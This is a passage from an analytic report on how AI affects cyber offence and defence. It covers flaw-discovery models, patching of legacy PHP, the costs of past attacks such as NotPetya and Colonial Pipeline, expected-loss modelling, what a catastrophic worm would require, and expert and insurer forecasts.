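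These proofs cover much less than the complete security of 123 libraries. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program given a larger input, or one that runs several threads at once, could still hit such an error. The FFmpeg flaw from Anthropic's earlier search, for example, needed a video frame with tens of thousands of slices, so a proof with a lower limit would have missed it. A proof about memory errors also can't rule out other flaws, such as a website showing one customer another's invoices. Within its limits, though, such a proof permanently rules out a whole class of attack, provided someone redoes it whenever the code changes.

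### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance is roughly how much each side has to invest to win. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked how it shifts when both sides invest more, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They argued that extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. For software flaws, the argument fits in one line. Suppose a program has N flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. If defenders fix everything they find, then on average:

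**flaws that only the attackers have = N × p × (1 − p)**

In this model, as better AI helps both sides find more flaws, the number that only attackers find first rises, then falls to zero. With 100 flaws, that number is nine when each side finds 10%, 25 when each finds half, nine again when each finds 90%, and zero when each finds them all.

The later improvement depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only a share r of them, the last part of the formula becomes (1 − r × p).

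| Share of 100 flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders fix all they find | Left for attackers if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

When r is one half or less, attackers gain from every improvement in the search, so better models for both sides would leave defenders worse off unless they also repaired more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies actually invest in defence.

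The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, but if both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who search first, because the flaws they repair are the ones attackers would have found. It is also the best reason to give defenders early access to strong models, although the advantage lasts only until attackers get equivalent ones.

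Not every technology follows this pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely across military examples, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. The balance can also mean several things, including the cost of attacking, the damage done and the incentive to attack first. For this reason, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side AI favours is less useful than finding ways to shift the balance towards defence.

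Defenders can slow attackers down after they get in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intrusion as a race between the attacker breaking through successive defences and the defender noticing. In a simplified version, an attacker with an even chance of getting past each defence or being caught there gets through ten of them about once in 1,000 tries. If detection becomes twice as fast, that drops to about once in 59,000, so the attacker needs nearly 60 times as many attempts. AI may speed up both attack and detection, but defenders can add delays, for instance by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave the network.

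### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

One reason for optimism is that a program has a finite number of flaws. If AI can find nearly all of them and maintainers fix them, attackers will eventually have none left to use. This is plausible for a program that rarely changes and has paid staff, and the proofs described above suggest that it may even be possible to confirm that some kinds of flaw are gone.

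But most programs keep changing. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a month and repair a fifth of all existing ones each month. The total eventually settles at about 500. If AI doubles the amount of new code without making it safer, the total settles at about 1,000. Searching new code before release, as Google's Big Sleep did with SQLite, works better because defenders don't have to race attackers to a flaw that never reaches users.

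Old systems are a harder problem, because a fix may not exist for them. PHP's developers repaired only version 8.2 and later. Of 5.1 million internet addresses found running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions the project no longer supports, and the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. Some operating-system vendors repair old versions themselves, so an old version number doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable. Owners of devices such as firewalls may not know that the devices contain PHP, and they depend on the manufacturer for updates. If the manufacturer no longer provides them, the only complete fix is to replace the device.

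Maintainers' time is scarce too. PHP has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, and Whittaker writes that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to pay for a security team. The grant came before Calif's report but two years too late for the memory flaw. The Foundation called the delay in fixing that flaw "a structural failure" and blamed its decision process as well as its lack of resources. It has since changed its rules so that its leaders hear much sooner about serious flaws whose repair has stalled.

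PHP's developers also have to decide which flaws don't need an emergency release. Two days after the October fixes, they announced another flaw that could let attackers run code, but only on sites with an unusual configuration. They advised people to switch off one feature until the next routine release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). A workaround like this makes a fix somewhat less urgent for maintainers, provided operators hear about it.

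Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects that several organisations will have to coordinate repairs in secret much more often as AI-assisted researchers examine the same basic software. She compares PHP2Shell to a famous flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system, so the difficulty of coordination is not new. But if such cases become frequent, the same few maintainers and distributors will have to manage several at once, which will make leaks more likely.

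### What governments have told defenders to do

In June the Five Eyes agencies called for a "whole-of-organisation and whole-of-society response" to AI-enabled attacks, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Act now*. The call is vague but sensible, because much of the work lies outside security departments. A security team can't replace an old firewall if nobody pays for it, and a small company can't repair a flaw in software it bought.

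The American agency, CISA, was much more specific about PHP, urging immediate patching on the day of the release. Once it had confirmed attacks on both flaws, it gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026). Eight days is fast compared with the earlier example, in which 76% of machines would still lack the fix by then. But most of the firewall break-ins that Dream found happened within three days. A deadline that starts only after someone confirms an attack tends to come too late for the first victims, though it can still protect everybody else.

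Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has put some effort into finding flaws before attackers do. It helps run the Government Cyber Coordination Centre and worked on the trial in the nine organisations. A second phase will add more departments and models and extend the search to code that the government doesn't publish. Attackers can't scan that code as easily, but it hasn't had the scrutiny that public code gets before release, so the models may find more flaws in it.

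## How much damage could such attacks do?

The most expensive cyberattack of the past decade, NotPetya in 2017, probably cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. AI makes another attack on that scale more likely, and a much larger one is possible. However, published estimates of the chances depend heavily on expert opinion. So far, AI has clearly made attacks faster and increased the number of targets, but there is little sign that it has made each attack more damaging.

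### What past attacks cost

NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, when Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It spread with the same stolen exploit as WannaCry. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it spread to computers patched against that exploit. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could recover the files, even by paying. Within hours it had crippled companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck.

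The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. People attribute this figure to the White House, but its public statement mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage", according to Insurance Journal (2018). Adding up individual victims' losses gives a lower figure. The security company Cybereason reached $592.5 million from companies' financial reports, then $892.5 million after FedEx announced its loss. The Irregular Warfare Initiative later found $4.9 billion in public figures and assumed that victims who published nothing had lost little. That assumption is reasonable for large listed companies but not for small or private ones, so the true total is probably higher.

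Even the known losses from NotPetya are uncertain. Cybereason counted $300 million in losses at FedEx in a single quarter, while a later tally put the company's losses at $1 billion. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the harm to Ukraine at no more than $560 million, so most of the cost fell on countries the attackers weren't targeting.

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 was much simpler. A criminal group called DarkSide got in with a leaked password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. The ransomware hit business computers, not the equipment that moves the fuel, but the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. The pipeline normally carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and panic buying emptied many petrol stations. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4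 million, and the Justice Department recovered roughly half of it. There is no good estimate of the total cost, but the ransom was clearly a small part of it.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days. Parametrix, which insures companies against outages, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered 10–20%, according to Longterm Wiki. An accident at one supplier did damage of roughly the same order as the NotPetya attack, without destroying any data.

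### What physical damage required

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, and Iran replaced them. Its makers, reportedly the United States and Israel, used four Windows zero-days. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to travel on USB drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the changes from the operators. Developing the worm took years of work, detailed knowledge of the plant and probably tests on real centrifuges.

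In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had got into the power companies' networks through deceptive emails at least six months earlier and had spent the time learning how the staff ran the grid. On the day of the attack they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A year later, hackers from the same group blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, using software that could operate the breakers itself.

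AI could reduce the skill and time these attacks require. One version of Mythos Preview has already completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial controls. But a model can't easily learn how a particular plant behaves without access to its documents or equipment, and it can't stop an engineer from closing a breaker by hand. Attacks that destroy data are therefore a more immediate danger than attacks that destroy machinery.

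### Frequency times severity

Expected loss is the average damage per year, which is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the damage each one does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split it into four factors:

**expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

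Doubling any factor doubles the expected loss, but some changes are harder to notice than others. Suppose a country suffers 10,000 routine attacks a year that cost $1 million each, and has a 5% chance each year of a single attack that costs $200 billion. The routine attacks and the huge one each add $10 billion to the expected annual loss. The huge attack never happens in about 60% of decades, and people who judge by their experience of such a decade will think the risk is half its true size. If AI doubled the annual chance of the huge attack to 10%, about 35% of decades would still pass without one.

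Historical losses are similarly uneven. The Loop counts $310.4 billion in losses from cyber catastrophes over 25 years, in 2023 dollars, and an average of $14.8 billion per event, which implies about 21 events. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 42% of the total. Their loss estimates are probably even rougher than NotPetya's, because much of the damage was working time lost across a huge number of computers.

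Routine attacks have cost more overall than catastrophic ones. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, while losses from the catastrophes in The Loop average about $12 billion a year. The two figures use different definitions, but the gap is large. Extreme events dominate expected loss only if the worst possible attack is far worse than any so far.

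### Which factor AI has changed

There is good evidence that AI has made attacks faster and increased the number of targets. CISA found both effects in the attacks it confirmed in December. The range of targets has probably widened too, as Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018.

The evidence on severity is much weaker. As far as public reports show, no AI-assisted attack has come close to NotPetya's cost. Faster attacks could change this if they finish before anyone responds. Altman, a director at CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, told Insurance Times that business interruption losses may therefore start to depend more on the ability to recover than on prevention.

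The International AI Safety Report judged in February that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. It judged AI's contribution to the rise in data theft and ransomware to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. By November the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* described the actual harm from criminal misuse of AI as "substantial" and the number of incidents as rising rapidly. Criminal misuse there includes fraud as well as hacking, and the number of incidents is a poor measure of how much damage each one did.

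Murray and colleagues tried to estimate all four factors for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In their estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained most of the increases. But human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight while playing five invented experts. For the ransomware scenario, which both covered, the humans' estimated increases were much larger than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

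### What a catastrophe would need

An attack much worse than NotPetya would probably need a flaw shared by many systems, a way to spread automatically, a destructive payload, victims that recover slowly, and someone willing to launch it.

AI has made the most difference to finding and exploiting shared flaws. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck. These work on widely used software, spread without anyone clicking on anything, and give the attacker high privileges. EternalBlue was one. Most of the AI-built exploits made public so far lack at least one of these properties. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits need a foothold on the machine, for example, and GPT-6 Astra's browser attack needs somebody to open a file. The October attacks on firewalls came closer, because they worked remotely and gave the attackers full control. (A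 practical attack on common encryption would be worse still.)

An attacker who has such an exploit can make it spread automatically without much difficulty. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread this way using ordinary code, and NotPetya took far less time than the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over one simulated network. A worm that had to query an AI model at each step would be slower and easier to stop, so the greater danger is that AI helps someone write a conventional worm.

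Payloads that erase data are easy to write, with or without AI. It is harder to predict how long victims will take to recover. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, while FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express was still restoring systems a month after the attack. Defenders can do more about recovery time than about any other condition, because organisations with backups that an intruder can't reach recover much faster.

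Finding somebody willing to launch the attack may be the biggest obstacle. Criminals usually want victims who can pay, and a worm that disables banks and payment systems makes it harder for them to do so. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, DarkSide said it wanted money and not "problems for society", and it shut down within days under pressure from the authorities. Governments that could build such a worm have to worry about retaliation and about damage to their own economies. NotPetya, for example, hit large Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

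But deterrence didn't stop Russia from launching NotPetya, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges against officers it had no way to arrest. Attackers may also misjudge how far a worm will spread and cause a catastrophe they didn't intend. And deterrence worked partly because few groups had elite exploits. If AI gives such exploits to thousands of people, deterrence will fail when even one of them is reckless or expects never to be identified.

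### What experts and insurers expect

GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025, before Mythos Preview. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the ability to build elite exploits was widely available. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. From the survey and its own model, GovAI concluded that if AI gave this ability to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers, worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. This was a pilot survey, and its results depend on a condition that hasn't clearly been met, but they address how much damage such attacks could do more directly than the larger surveys do.

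*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, those who rated "weapons and cyberattacks" gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from them by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so the chance for cyberattacks alone must be lower, by an unknown amount. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm even with precautions, which suggests that they were generally pessimistic or didn't consider $100 billion a very high threshold.

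The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports still higher chances, with a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). But these forecasts cover any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. An accident involving AI-controlled vehicles could qualify, so the forecasts are of little use for estimating the risk from cyberattacks.

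Insurers' models cover shorter periods and smaller changes. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates a 25% chance that insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, ends up 10 percentage points above plan over a year, and a 10% chance that it ends up 20 points above. It puts the chance of a 30-point rise in the low single digits. If that chance is 3% a year, such a rise should happen about once in 33 years, but US insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, as ransomware spread. This is a reason to doubt that the model is too pessimistic, though one example doesn't prove it wrong.

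Cyber insurance prices are weak evidence about how much damage a rare disaster could do. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reports that prices were still falling in October despite that warning from the head of JPMorgan. Dimon's figure isn't a measurement, whereas insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, so their prices deserve some weight. But S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* finds that prices are falling while losses become more frequent, and that competition is leading some insurers to cover more. Prices also reflect only insured losses, and most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage was uninsured.

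### The sceptical case and correlated failure

Sceptics can point out that most attackers already succeed by simple means. DarkSide stopped a major pipeline with one password, so a better exploit would have added little. According to The Loop, about 93% of the losses from cyber catastrophes came before 2008, although the world has become far more dependent on computers since then. Defences, backups and automatic updates presumably explain part of this. Predictions of disaster have also failed recently. In October, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described worries that AI-assisted hackers could disable large parts of the internet, but the PHP flaws behind much of that alarm led to few known break-ins.

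This is a strong case against expecting a catastrophe in any particular year, but a weaker argument about the worst case, because it mostly concerns attacks that hit one organisation at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the attacks are independent, more than 20 companies will be hit in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies share one flaw and fail together, the expected loss is the same, but once in a hundred years, on average, they will lose $10 billion at once.

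Recovery also gets harder when many companies need it at once. A company that loses its servers can normally hire specialists, buy replacements and rely on suppliers that still work. After an attack on a shared system, thousands of companies would compete for the same specialists, and their suppliers might be offline too. The CrowdStrike outage was a mild example, because the data survived and the company that caused the problem helped repair it. An attacker would destroy data and hinder repairs, and might strike again while they were under way.

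Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, have long worried about shared cloud providers, operating systems and popular software, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. AI adds another shared dependency. CyberCube warns that if companies come to rely on AI for core operations, a failure at a provider of models or computing power could cause losses across many industries at once, Artemis reports. Insurers currently treat AI as amplifying familiar losses, so their risk models may leave out this risk. Losses could also spread easily between banks, since each depends on payments from the others. In October the G7's finance ministers approved exercises to rehearse frontier-AI attacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*).
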